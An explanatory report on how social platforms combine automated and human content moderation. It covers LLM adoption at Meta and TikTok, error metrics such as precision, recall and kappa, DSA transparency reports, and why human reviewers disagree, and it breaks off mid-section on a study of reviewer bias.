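# Automated content moderation and human review: accuracy, fairness and user trust

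## How posts are moderated, and how the work moved from people to machines

Content moderation means deciding whether a post or account breaks a platform's rules or the law, and acting on that decision. A platform can delete a post, rank it lower in people's feeds, restrict who sees it, or suspend the account behind it. According to the European Commission, 99% of platforms' moderation decisions in the European Union in the first half of 2025 enforced their own terms and conditions.

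For years, people made most moderation decisions. A human reviewer, usually employed by a contractor, judges a post against the platform's written rules. Automated moderation uses software to find posts that may break the rules, decide what to do about them, or both. A decision counts as fully automated when no person saw the post before the platform acted. On some of the largest services, most removals are now fully automated, and large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have begun to decide cases that software used to pass to a human reviewer.

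### The path of a post

Suppose a user uploads a photograph to a large social network. An early check compares it with files that the platform has already banned. *Algorithmic content moderation*, a 2020 primer by Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach, calls this hash-matching. A hash is a short string of digits, computed from a file, that serves as its fingerprint. The software computes the photograph's hash and looks for it in a list of hashes of banned files, such as known images of child sexual abuse. An ordinary hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so platforms also use perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses a picture. The software counts the digits in which two perceptual hashes differ and treats a small enough difference as a match. Hash-matching finds only copies, so it misses a new photograph of child sexual abuse, whose hash is not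 yet on the list.

If nothing matches, the post goes to the classifiers. A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples, often thousands of posts that people have marked by hand as breaking a particular rule or not. It takes in the text, image or video and gives a score for how likely the post is to break that rule. A post might score 0.83 for hate speech and 0.02 for nudity.

Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is hate speech or graphic violence, and a separate system that then determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a review team. The second system acts on scores above set cut-offs. In an invented example, a platform might automatically delete posts that score above 0.95, send those between 0.6 and 0.95 to a reviewer, and leave the rest alone. The caption that scored 0.83 would go to a reviewer. Passing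 a case from the machine to a person because the prediction is uncertain or the stakes are high is called deferral.

Classifiers depend heavily on labelled examples, so when users coin a new slur or the company rewrites a rule, people have to label new examples before the model can learn the difference. With a large language model, the platform instead supplies the written policy together with the post and asks for a decision, often with reasons. The platform can then apply a policy change by editing the text it gives the model. However, Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) explain in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, a survey of the field, that checking every post this way is often too slow and costly for a big platform. Engineers therefore tend to screen posts with smaller, faster classifiers first and use the language model for grey areas, such as sarcasm or complicated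 harassment, that would otherwise go to a human reviewer.

Language models also help with tasks surrounding the moderation decision. They can summarise a long comment thread or video transcript for a reviewer, draft the explanation sent to the user, and label the examples used to train classifiers. Kath and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Horych on the related problem of media bias, in which three language models produced 48,330 labels by majority vote. Classifiers trained only on those labels performed nearly as well as classifiers trained on experts' labels, and sometimes better. So the labelling that every classifier once needed people to do can be at least partly automated.

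Posts that the software leaves to people go into reviewers' queues. Meta's *How review teams work* explains that each reviewer has a queue and goes through it one post at a time. Some posts need only a glance, such as a nude picture that the software missed. Others require context. Whether a remark is bullying, for example, often depends on how the two people know each other, and the post alone may not show that.

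A post can also enter the queue when a user reports it, but this does not guarantee that a person will look at it. Meta told the news site Axios that it weighed how serious a threat the content was likely to pose and how widely it was likely to spread, but declined to say how many reports no reviewer sees (*Facebook's content-review black hole*, 2023).

A platform that removes or restricts a post should tell the user. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union law that governs how online services handle content, makes this a duty. The platform must send a "statement of reasons" that explains the decision and cites the law or term of service behind it, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. Anonymised copies go into a public database, which the Commission has run since September 2023. The user can appeal to the platform,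 and the DSA also provides for dispute settlement outside the courts. A few hard cases on Facebook and Instagram go on to the Oversight Board, a panel that Meta set up to review its decisions.

### From user reports to language models

The early system had few of these steps. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) says that when the company began reviewing content more than a decade earlier, it relied on users to report what they thought was inappropriate, and its teams then checked the reported posts one at a time. The company described the growing role of technology as the biggest change since then. During the later 2010s, the large platforms added trained classifiers to file matching, and in 2020 Gorwa and colleagues described both tools as in use at scale on Facebook, YouTube and Twitter. They linked the trend to government pressure for quick answers to hate speech and misinformation.

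The pandemic sped up the move to automation. In the spring of 2020 reviewers could not work from their offices, so platforms relied on software instead, which affected both wrongful removals and missed violations. A month into this change, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, argued that the new automation should be temporary, transparent and easy to appeal. Six years later two of the group's writers, York and McSherry (2026), returned to the subject in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, whose title acknowledges that the automation was not temporary.

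Capable language models reached the general public in late 2022 and 2023, and by 2025 platforms were reporting them in live use. Meta's quarterly integrity report, quoted in an NPR story that the radio station WYSU (2025) carried that May, said the company was then using language models to take posts out of reviewers' queues when it was "highly confident" they broke no rules. TikTok's *Q3 2025 Quarterly Safety Report* mentions a pilot of language models to improve accuracy and speed.

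In March 2026 Meta went further, announcing that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI systems across its apps and rely less on outside vendors for enforcement. Those vendors include Accenture, and the new tools build on large language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta (2026) says software will take over repetitive reviews of graphic content, and areas such as drug sales and scams where offenders keep changing their tactics. People will keep making the riskiest decisions, including those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

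According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares an AI system's output with the judgements of its most experienced reviewers before the system makes real decisions. It moves to what it calls "AI-first enforcement" only where the system has consistently done better than existing methods. Meta sets the benchmarks, runs the tests and judges the results itself.

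### The position in 2026

Much of what outsiders know about staffing and automation comes from the moderation reports that the DSA requires the largest platforms to publish at least every six months. The reports must cover human moderators and the error rates of automated systems. Since February 2026 they have followed a common format, which makes figures easier to compare across companies, although each company still compiles its own.

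TikTok's report for the first half of 2026 shows that the company removed around 104 million uploads in the EU for breaking its rules, 94.1% of them without human review, according to the trade publication Social Media Today (2026). Social Media Today gave a similar share, 93.8%, for the previous half-year. People were still involved in about six million removals in the first half of 2026. The percentages also exclude posts that a reviewer examined and left up, so they are a poor guide to how much reviewing people still do.

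Staffing numbers have changed more. *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* (Kroet, 2024) reported in October 2024 that TikTok had 6,354 people moderating EU content in the first half of that year, slightly more than at the end of 2023. Two years later the number was 3,738, a fall of 41%. Most of that drop came before 2026, since the latest count is 64 higher than the one before it. TikTok has 189 million monthly users in the EU, so it now has roughly one moderator for every 50,000 of them. Automation probably explains a good part of the decline, but the totals do not separate it from other reasons for cutting staff.

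The best figures for Meta come from a leak reported by the Financial Times in June 2026. According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), the newspaper reported that language models had already replaced half of all requests for human review at the company, and that Meta wanted them to handle 90% of moderation tasks for certain content types by the end of the year. Hutchinson's (2026) headline, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, presents the target for tasks as a target for staff, but a company can automate most of a task without dismissing the same share of its people.

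TikTok's 94.1% is a share of all removals, while Meta's half is a share of only the cases that its older software would have left to people. The figures therefore don't show that Meta automates less. The older software already handled a large portion of the work. In October 2023, Meta (2023) wrote that it removed millions of posts and accounts a day, most of them automatically. Language models are now reducing the number of cases left for people.

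It is less clear how many reviewers have gone. An undated Meta page, *Detecting violations*, gives a figure of over 15,000 worldwide, which is best read as the number before the 2026 cuts. According to heise online, the first to lose work are contractors whose agreements Meta does not renew. In November 2026, Meta employees told the Guardian that in-house teams had shrunk too, but second-hand accounts of that article differ on how much. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) puts some teams at two-thirds or half of their former size. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) is the safer guide because it directly quotes the Guardian's sentence, which says some teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. The same employees complained that the AI systems miss nuance and remove harmless posts. Meta denied that its moderation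 is dysfunctional and pointed to internal tests in which the systems made fewer mistakes than people.

### Why platforms made the change

Volume is the oldest reason for automating moderation. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), users produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram in a single quarter of 2025, or more than two billion a day. Even one billion a day, shared among 15,000 reviewers, would mean about 67,000 posts each, or more than two a second through an eight-hour shift. No plausible amount of hiring could close that gap. But volume explains the use of classifiers much better than the more recent move to language models. Reviewers only ever saw the small share of posts that software or users had picked out, and they were handling that share, however imperfectly, until language models arrived.

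Speed matters because a post does its harm while people are looking at it. Software can act before anyone complains, whereas reported posts may wait in a queue for review. In its first report under the EU's code of conduct on illegal hate speech, TikTok stated that, of the content it removed for breaking its rules, it took down 96.3% before a user reported it. Of the content that users did flag, it reviewed 88.7% within 24 hours, according to Social Media Today.

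The companies say less about cost. People who spoke to the Financial Times put the savings from Meta's programme in the billions of dollars and said they would help pay for the company's spending on AI. Meta denies that motive and cites quality. A platform that relies on people must also find and pay reviewers for each language it serves. Meta says its new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, and that it can raise capacity in any of them as needed.

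Reviewers spend their shifts looking at violence, abuse and hatred, and sparing them that exposure is the strongest humane argument for automation. The recent evidence is mostly journalism about working conditions, which does not establish how many reviewers fall ill or how badly. Harrison Dupré notes that Sama, for years Meta's moderation contractor in Africa, has been called a "sweatshop" for its treatment of poorly paid staff. Automation does not necessarily end the exposure, because someone has to look at the examples from which a model learns. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026), a newsletter from the Australian university, cites a 2023 Time investigation into Kenyan contractors who earned less than two dollars an hour labelling some of the most extreme material used to train an earlier model of ChatGPT. They were not platform moderators, but the material was similarly disturbing. Such jobs are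 also insecure. More than 1,000 Kenyan annotators lost theirs in February 2026, when Meta abruptly ended a contract.

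## How moderation mistakes are counted

Meta answered its employees' complaints by saying that its AI systems made fewer mistakes than people in internal tests. There are several ways to count mistakes, and the same system can look nearly perfect by one and poor by another.

### Four outcomes and four measures

Before anyone can count errors, someone has to decide the right answer for each post, called the reference label. This label usually comes from people who apply the platform's own rules, and they do not always agree. Measured against it, each decision is a true positive (TP), false positive (FP), true negative (TN) or false negative (FN), where "positive" means that the system acted on the post.

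| | The post breaks the rules | The post is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **The platform removes it** | Correct removal (true positive, TP) | Wrongful removal (false positive, FP) |
| **The platform leaves it up** | Missed violation (false negative, FN) | Correctly left alone (true negative, TN) |

"Removal" stands here for any action against a post, including a demotion or a restriction. The usual measures are all fractions made from these four counts:

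- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN), the share of all decisions that were right.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of removed posts that really broke the rules.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of rule-breaking posts that the platform removed.
- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless posts that the platform removed.

Precision is the share of removed posts that deserved removal, while the false-positive rate is the share of harmless posts that were wrongly removed. On a large platform, harmless posts vastly outnumber removals, so the false-positive rate can be very low even when many of the removals were mistakes.

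### The effect of rare violations

Suppose that users upload a billion posts to a platform, and that 0.1% of them, or one million, break the rules. The platform's software has a recall of 90%, so it correctly removes 900,000 of these posts and misses 100,000. Its false-positive rate is 0.1%, so it also removes 999,000 of the 999 million harmless posts. In total it removes 1,899,000 posts, of which 900,000 broke the rules. Its precision is therefore about 47%, and more than half of its removals are wrongful even though it removes only 0.1% of harmless posts.

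When violations are rare, accuracy mostly measures the share of posts that are harmless. If a million of a platform's billion posts break the rules, software that catches 900,000 of them but wrongly removes a million harmless posts is 99.89% accurate. Removing nothing would be slightly more accurate, at 99.9%, because the only errors would be the million violations left up.

To raise its precision to 90% without catching fewer violations, the software would have to cut wrongful removals to 100,000, a false-positive rate of about 0.01%, or one harmless post in 10,000. Precision can also improve without any change to the software. If 1% of posts broke the rules instead of 0.1%, the same system would make nine million correct removals and 990,000 wrongful ones, and its precision would be 90%. A moderation system can therefore look more precise during a wave of spam and less precise when fewer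 posts break the rules.

The 0.1% in the example is realistic for a single type of violation. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) estimates that adult nudity and sexual activity made up 0.07% to 0.08% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, and violent and graphic content 0.20% to 0.21%. Meta calls this measure prevalence. It is based on views, so one missed video seen by a million people counts as much as a million missed posts each seen by one person. Precision is based on posts, so readers cannot simply combine the two to work out how many violations Meta misses.

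Rarity also makes recall much harder to measure than precision. A company can measure precision by checking a sample of what it removed, but to measure recall it has to find violations that both its software and its users missed. On the invented platform, 100,000 violations remain among roughly 998 million posts that stayed up, so a person would have to read about a million of those posts to find 100. A company can save labour by drawing more of the sample from posts that a classifier scored as suspicious, but it then risks overlooking violations that the classifier mistook for harmless posts, which a measure of recall should include.

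### Meta's precision figures

For years, Meta's public reports gave the number of posts it acted on, the number of appeals and the number of posts it restored. Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* shows how little these counts reveal about errors. In late 2024, Meta's actions against adult nudity and sexual activity roughly doubled in a single quarter, to 66.6 million. That figure doesn't show whether users posted more of it, the software became better at finding it, or the company started removing harmless pictures. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number of successful ones more than doubled, which suggests that at least some of the extra removals were wrongful. Davy warns against calculating precision from successful appeals, because many people never appeal and some groups appeal more readily than others.

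In 2019, outside experts commissioned by Facebook asked the company to publish precision and recall. According to Davy, Facebook replied that ambiguous cases would complicate such measures, although it already used them internally. In August 2025, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) still described progress as a cut of more than 75% in US enforcement mistakes, a relative change that leaves the actual error rate unknown. Davy's remark that Meta does not publish its precision is now out of date, since the company released its first worldwide estimates in December 2025.

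Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains how the company samples posts it acted on and has people label each one again as breaking the rules or not. Two people may label the same post, and a third decides if they disagree. The share that the labellers judge to be violations is the estimate of precision. Meta puts a 95% range around this estimate to account for sampling error. For instance, if labellers checked 1,000 removals and upheld 900, the range would be about 88% to 92%. To narrow it to half a percentage point either side, they would need to check about 14,000.

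A larger sample does not correct labellers' mistakes. Meta acknowledges that labellers sometimes make mistakes, but says these typically do not affect the result. Random mistakes may partly cancel out, but if labellers have learned the same misreading of a rule as the reviewers whose decisions they check, they will confirm the resulting wrongful removals. Labellers also apply Meta's policies as written, so they count a removal under a badly drafted rule as correct.

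The precision measure covers most, but not all, of Meta's enforcement of its Community Standards on Facebook and Instagram, and it combines the decisions of software and human reviewers in one number. It does not count missed violations, so a company could raise its precision by removing only the most blatant posts.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. At the end of the first half of 2026, the averages were about 91% and 92%, respectively. The wrongful share of removals therefore fell from as much as 13% to about 8% on Instagram and hardly changed on Facebook. In late 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for what Meta called "a very brief period", but the company did not count this as a change in its general error rate.

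In its 2025 results, Meta reported that about one removal in ten was an error and that less than 0.1% of all content produced on the two platforms was removed by mistake. Both figures describe the same mistakes, first as a share of removals and then as a share of all content. Meta removed less than 1% of content, so it took down at most 100 of every 10,000 posts, about 10 of them wrongly. The larger fraction is one minus Meta's precision. The smaller is very nearly its false-positive rate, since almost all posts are harmless.

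Nightingale, writing for the Post Millennial, a conservative American news site, reports Meta's totals for the quarter as more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, or around 570,000 a day combined. This is still well under the 0.1% because users produced hundreds of billions of posts. Even if they produced only 200 billion, the mistakes came to about one post in 3,800.

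Meta's prevalence figures also depend on people labelling samples, so a change in labelling can change the published number. In the last quarter of 2025, the measured prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram rose by roughly half, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%. Meta said prevalence only "appeared to increase" because the company had changed how it trained reviewers and organised their work, which led them to label the samples differently.

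Meta also announced in March 2026 that AI tools would help measure prevalence in its next reports. Those reports show that adult nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta credits to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. If Meta introduced the new measurement method on schedule, the change in method could account for part of the fall. A more basic risk is that if similar models are used for both enforcement and measurement, they could miss the same type of violation in both.

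### Accuracy reports under the Digital Services Act

The error rates in the DSA reports cover only the software, unlike Meta's worldwide figure. Article 15 of the law requires these rates, and Article 42 requires the largest platforms to break them down by official EU language. At first the companies chose their own indicators. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which covers the first half of that year, uses an "automation overturn rate", the percentage of automated actions that Meta later reversed. Meta calls this rate only approximately indicative, because some errors are never reversed and some reversals do not correct an error.

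The overturn rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together, but for ordinary posts on Facebook it ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. The combined rate is probably lower than the rate for any language because it covers everything the software acted on, including accounts. In those six months, automation closed 105 million Facebook accounts in the EU and removed 19 million ordinary posts. Owners contested few of the closures, which probably pulled the combined rate far below the rate for posts. Davy considers the information that companies have supplied under Article 15 "essentially meaningless", and the mismatch between the combined rate and the language rates published with it gives his view some support.

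The common format was supposed to improve matters. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (European Commission, 2024) required the largest platforms to use it starting with the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collected the results for eight social networks. The first three columns of figures below show what the companies reported about their automated moderation, and the last column is calculated from them.

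| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of rule-breaking posts among those tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.0000 | 0.9600 | 0.5200 | under 1% |
| YouTube (user content) | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 | about 1% |
| Instagram | 1.0000 | 0.9700 | 0.7300 | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 0.9900 | 0.9800 | 0.8700 | about 7% |
| YouTube (ads) | 0.9770 | 0.9627 | 0.9996 | about 59% |
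| Pinterest | 0.9200 | 0.9600 | 0.9300 | about 74% |
| X | 0.9884 | 0.9980 | 0.9865 | about 75% |
| TikTok | 0.9180 | 0.9760 | 0.9380 | about 96% |
| Snapchat | 0.8400 | 0.9400 | 0.9500 | over 100%, so impossible |

The arithmetic works because accuracy, precision and recall all come from the same four counts. Let *s* be the share of tested posts that broke the rules, with *A*, *P* and *R* for accuracy, precision and recall. Missed violations then make up *s*(1 − *R*) of all the tested posts, and wrongful removals make up *sR*(1/*P* − 1). Together they must equal the total share of errors, 1 − *A*. Solving for *s* gives

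*s* = (1 − *A*) / (1 + *R*/*P* − 2*R*).

For TikTok this is 0.082 divided by about 0.085, or 96%. The results are approximate because several companies seem to have rounded to two decimal places. They also hold only if a company calculated all three measures on the same set of posts. Snapchat evidently did not, since a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.95 are incompatible with an accuracy as low as 0.84 on any single set. It may have averaged figures from different countries or systems.

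Facebook and TikTok appear to have tested their software on different kinds of material. Facebook's figures fit a set that resembles ordinary traffic, in which nearly everything is harmless, while TikTok's fit a set in which nearly everything broke the rules, most likely posts that software or users had already flagged. Such a set would leave out violations that nobody had noticed, so missing them could not lower TikTok's recall. TikTok's recall of 0.938 is therefore not evidence that it catches a larger share of violations than Facebook, whose software, by the company's own account, misses almost half.

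Accuracy ranks the two companies in the opposite order, which is just as misleading. Facebook's harmless posts raise its accuracy to 1.0000 despite the violations it missed. On a set of posts like TikTok's, software that removed every post would be right about 96% of the time, which is higher than the 91.8% that TikTok reported.

The strangest entry is YouTube's recall of 0.0015 for user content, which taken literally means that the software caught one violation in about 670. YouTube also reported an accuracy of 0.9892, but software that never removed anything would score the same if about 1% of videos and comments broke the rules. Trujillo and colleagues do not explain the recall figure. A literal reading is hard to believe, because YouTube's recall for ads is 0.9996. The company may have credited its software only with removals that involved no person, and compared them with a very broad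 estimate of all violations. The figure may also be a mistake. Trujillo and colleagues found other faults in the same part of YouTube's report, which gave ranges of values instead of averages. The regulation allows companies to publish corrected versions as long as they mark them clearly.

Meta reported a precision of 0.96 for Facebook and 0.97 for Instagram under the DSA, well above the 90% and 87% that it gave as worldwide minimums for part of the same period. The DSA figures cover automated decisions in the EU, whereas the worldwide figures also include decisions by human reviewers, who receive the harder cases. That difference could explain some of the gap but probably not all of it. In the first half of 2025, software made 81% of Facebook's removals of ordinary posts in the EU. If the share was similar worldwide and the software was right 96% of the time, reviewers would have to be right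 on only 64% of their removals for the average to be 90%. Error rates may also be higher in other regions and languages than in Europe.

How Meta calculates precision could matter too. If every error were reversed and every reversal corrected an error, Meta's earlier overturn rate of 4.1% would correspond to a precision of 95.9%, almost exactly what Facebook reported for the following half-year. This may well be a coincidence, but if Meta did derive its DSA precision from reversals, the figure would leave out every wrongful removal that the company never reversed.

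The companies have since published reports for the first half of 2026, but Social Media Today's coverage of Meta's report led with user numbers rather than error rates.

### Reports that contradict the public database

The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) also presents the new format as a way to check companies' reports against the public database of their decisions. Trujillo and colleagues did this with 630 million statements of reasons, comparing how many times each company said it had enforced its own terms on its own initiative with the number of such actions in the database. For Facebook and Pinterest, the two totals were within about 10% of each other. TikTok reported 259 million actions, while the database held 169 million. Snapchat reported 19.8 million against 0.7 million in the database, YouTube about 30 million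 against about 170,000 for user content, and X 20.9 million against none.

Calculating the number of mistakes from a precision figure requires a reliable total. YouTube's precision of 0.8635 means that about 14% of removals were wrongful. If that rate applied to all of these actions, there would be about four million errors based on the total in the company's report, but about 23,000 based on the total in the database.

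The companies' reports and database entries also differ on which decisions were automated, and the DSA's accuracy figures are supposed to cover only automated decisions. Meta describes extensive automated moderation in its reports but marked none of its database entries as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its entries as manual, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible because X recorded almost every decision on the day the post appeared. They suspect that separate teams or procedures inside the same company produce the reports and the database entries.

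Not every company broke its figures down by language. X covered seven of 24 languages. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest did neither. Snapchat explained that it does not generally track the language of posts. A national figure is a poor substitute in a country like Belgium, where a system could work well in French and badly in Dutch without the figure revealing the difference.

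Trujillo and colleagues audited the reporting but did not judge any moderation decisions. They could not have done so from the database, because each entry records the type of action and the reason for it but does not include or identify the post. Every precision and recall figure in the table therefore depends on reference labels that outsiders cannot check.

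## Why human reviewers make mistakes

The people whose labels train and test moderation software also make mistakes. Facebook's chief executive once said that his reviewers' error rate was above one in ten for some kinds of content. Reviewers make errors when they are tired or rushed, they misread complicated rules, and they disagree about what a post means even when they know the rules well.

### The job

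The most detailed account of the work is *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (Barrett, 2020), a New York University report that draws heavily on interviews with former Facebook reviewers. The interviewees were few, and several were suing the company or considering it. Christopher Gray, who started at a Dublin contractor in 2017, said he had 30 to 60 seconds for each item and reviewed 600 to 800 in an eight-hour shift. When the queue backed up, he reviewed 1,000, which leaves less than 29 seconds each even without a break. Valera Zaicev reviewed posts from the former Soviet republics, which often involved threats and slurs in several languages. His daily target rose from 60–80 items to 350, cutting the time for each from at least six minutes to about 80 seconds. He said reviewers under such pressure tend to leave up material that should be removed.

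Facebook told Barrett that its contractors did not enforce quotas and encouraged reviewers to take the time they needed. YouTube said in 2020 that its moderators could not review content for more than five hours a day, according to Digital Trends. That limit should reduce fatigue, but it does not give reviewers more time for each post.

The rules take time to learn, and they change. Gray described his training as eight days of slides, although Facebook calls its training extensive. In 2018 the company's guidelines listed 18 types of violent or graphic content to remove, and its policy team met every few weeks to discuss changes. Many rules have exceptions. Facebook banned most nudity but allowed historically significant images, so a reviewer had to recognise such a picture in seconds. Monika Bickert, who ran the policy team, told Barrett that detailed rules were meant to leave reviewers as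 little discretion as possible. Detailed rules also give reviewers more to remember and more to get wrong.

A second reviewer, called a quality auditor, checks the decisions. Facebook generally set its review sites a goal of 98% accuracy. Auditors also counted it as an error when a reviewer removed the right post but picked the wrong reason from a long menu. Gray and a colleague said they lost their jobs when their scores slipped to the mid-90s. Reviewers could dispute an auditor's ruling, and one in Florida estimated that he got two-thirds of his errors overturned. An audit score therefore measures how often a reviewer and an auditor agreed once any disputes were settled.

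### The "one in ten" estimate

Mark Zuckerberg wrote in a November 2018 note that, for some types of content, Facebook's reviewers decided wrongly in "more than 1 out of every 10 cases". The note's full text appears in an email released by the Dutch Ministry of Health (2020). People often credit the estimate to Barrett, who was quoting Zuckerberg. Barrett's quotation leaves out the qualification about types of content, so the figure reads like an average for all content. Zuckerberg did not explain how the company had measured it.

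Barrett also applied the 10% error rate to the three million items that users and software flagged daily, and calculated that Facebook made 300,000 mistakes a day. In his note, Zuckerberg put the number of items reviewed at just over two million, which would give about 200,000 mistakes.

Zuckerberg's estimate is now eight years old and describes a workforce that Meta has since begun to replace. It covers all of the reviewers' decisions, including decisions to leave a post up, whereas Meta's 2025 finding that about one removal in ten was an error covers only removals and includes those made by software.

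His estimate is hard to reconcile with audit scores of about 95 percent from around the same time. Hard categories such as hate speech may have had far more errors than the average queue. Successful disputes would also have raised the scores, as would any cases where auditors and reviewers misread a post in the same way.

### Slips, misreadings and disagreements

A slip is a decision that the reviewer would change after a second, careful look. Long shifts and short handling times make slips more likely. So does boredom, and reviewers at one site in Texas told Bloomberg in 2019 that many of them streamed films while they worked.

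A reviewer who has misread a rule will make the same mistake every time they apply it, and everyone who had the same training may make it too. Zaicev said his supervisors did not know the slurs or extremist groups of the region whose posts they oversaw, so they could hardly have corrected him.

More time and training cannot resolve some disagreements. Gray once deleted a picture of a baby with closed eyes and limp arms, with an adult's foot on its chest, because he thought it showed a violent death. The auditor saw too little evidence that the baby was dead, so the picture went back up and the audit recorded an error by Gray. Both men knew the rule but disagreed about what the picture showed.

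Zuckerberg blamed the vast majority of mistakes on applying the nuances of the policies, not on disagreement about what the policies should be. His explanation does not establish how many mistakes came from misreading the content, because two people can accept the same policy and still understand a joke or a picture differently.

### Measuring agreement

Researchers estimate how much people disagree by giving several of them the same posts. The simplest measure is the percentage of posts on which they agree, but this looks impressive whenever violations are rare. Suppose that two reviewers each judge the same 1,000 posts:

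| | Reviewer B removes | Reviewer B leaves up |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer A removes** | 20 | 20 |
| **Reviewer A leaves up** | 20 | 940 |

They agree on 960 posts, or 96%. But each removes only 4% of posts, so they would often agree even if they chose at random. Both would remove a post 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16% of the time and both would leave it up 0.96 × 0.96 = 92.16% of the time, which makes 92.32% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa is the agreement above chance, divided by the most that was possible:

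κ = (0.96 − 0.9232) / (1 − 0.9232) ≈ 0.48.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Here the two reviewers agreed on removing only 20 of the 60 posts that at least one of them wanted to remove. If each had removed half of all the posts, the same 96% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.92. Fleiss' kappa applies a similar correction to three or more people, and Krippendorff's alpha can also be used with missing labels and graded answers.

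In *AnimalFarm* (2026), a study of hateful AI-generated images, two people agreed on 96.0% of labels, but alpha, which adjusts for chance agreement, was only 0.562. They seldom disagreed about a noose, but often disagreed about whether a choice of colour or clothing was a racist reference.

Kappa and alpha can be low even when reviewers work carefully. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports four sets of political texts in which fewer than 14% of labels were positive. Raw agreement was above 85% in each set, but alpha was below 0.45. With only 100 texts in a set, changing a single label could shift alpha substantially.

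Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) collected labels for 540,000 tweets in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*. Three trained native speakers judged each tweet as hateful, merely offensive or neutral, following Twitter's written policy. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.50 overall and ranged from 0.36 in Spanish to 0.65 in Turkish. Part of that disagreement was over whether tweets were offensive or neutral, neither of which broke the hate speech rule. For scams, kappa averaged only 0.25 across languages, even though raw agreement exceeded 97%. Kappa was higher for adult content, at 0.71.

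Other studies of hate speech find similar levels of agreement. *Explain the Flag* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.54 for English, 0.65 for Greek and 0.74 for French. Of the English texts, 29% got at least one "yes" and one "no". Experienced moderators also disagree. Moderators of a popular Reddit forum had a kappa of 0.46 and disagreed on 29% of removed posts, according to an earlier study cited in *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021).

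### Accuracy when every labeller counts

When reviewers disagree, developers usually treat the majority's answer as correct and grade their software against it. Gordon and colleagues asked how software would score if the minority's judgments counted too. Their main example was a collection of 1.8 million online comments from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Four to ten people had judged whether each comment was toxic.

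Gordon and colleagues first had to separate steady opinions from slips. The Jigsaw data included about 100,000 cases of someone judging the same comment more than once. If a person departs from their usual answer with probability *p*, two of their labels for the same comment will conflict with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). On comments that 55–60% of labellers called toxic, people contradicted themselves 29% of the time, so *p* was about 18%. The average for the whole collection was 12%. They used these rates to remove the estimated noise, then compared each of the software's decisions with each remaining opinion. If seven people in ten steadily think a comment is toxic, software that flags it is right for seven of them and wrong for three.

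Researchers tested a model based on a popular design from a public competition. Their main measure was ROC AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model gets 1. The model scored 0.973 against majority labels but only 0.726 against individual opinions, and its recall fell from 0.827 to 0.499.

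Better software would not have closed most of that gap. A hypothetical classifier that always matched the majority reached a ROC AUC of only 0.734, with a recall of 0.494, because about half of all steady "toxic" opinions came from people who were outvoted. The real model could still have improved on precision, where it scored 0.514 and the hypothetical one 0.774. The 0.734 limit applies only to yes-or-no decisions. Software that ranked comments by the share of people who found them toxic could score higher, but a platform still has to decide whether to remove each comment.

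When Gordon and colleagues applied the same method to a test in which people choose the meaning of an ambiguous word, the imaginary classifier was still 99.7% accurate. The drop for toxicity is therefore due more to the subject than to the method. However, the Jigsaw labellers were crowd workers giving their view of a comment, so the results do not measure how often trained reviewers misapply a platform's rules.

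### Moderators and the more powerful party

Majority votes also fail when most voters share a bias. In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested this with disputes between customers and businesses on Dianping, a Chinese review site where volunteers vote on which side is more reasonable. They took 100 real disputes and made altered versions, each adding or changing one feature that might give a party more weight, such as a reference to platform rules, a threat, an offer of compensation or technical language. Fifty users of such sites, not professional moderators, each made 70 judgements on a five-point scale from strong support for the merchant to strong support for the customer. Half worked alone, and the other half saw suggestions labelled as coming from AI.

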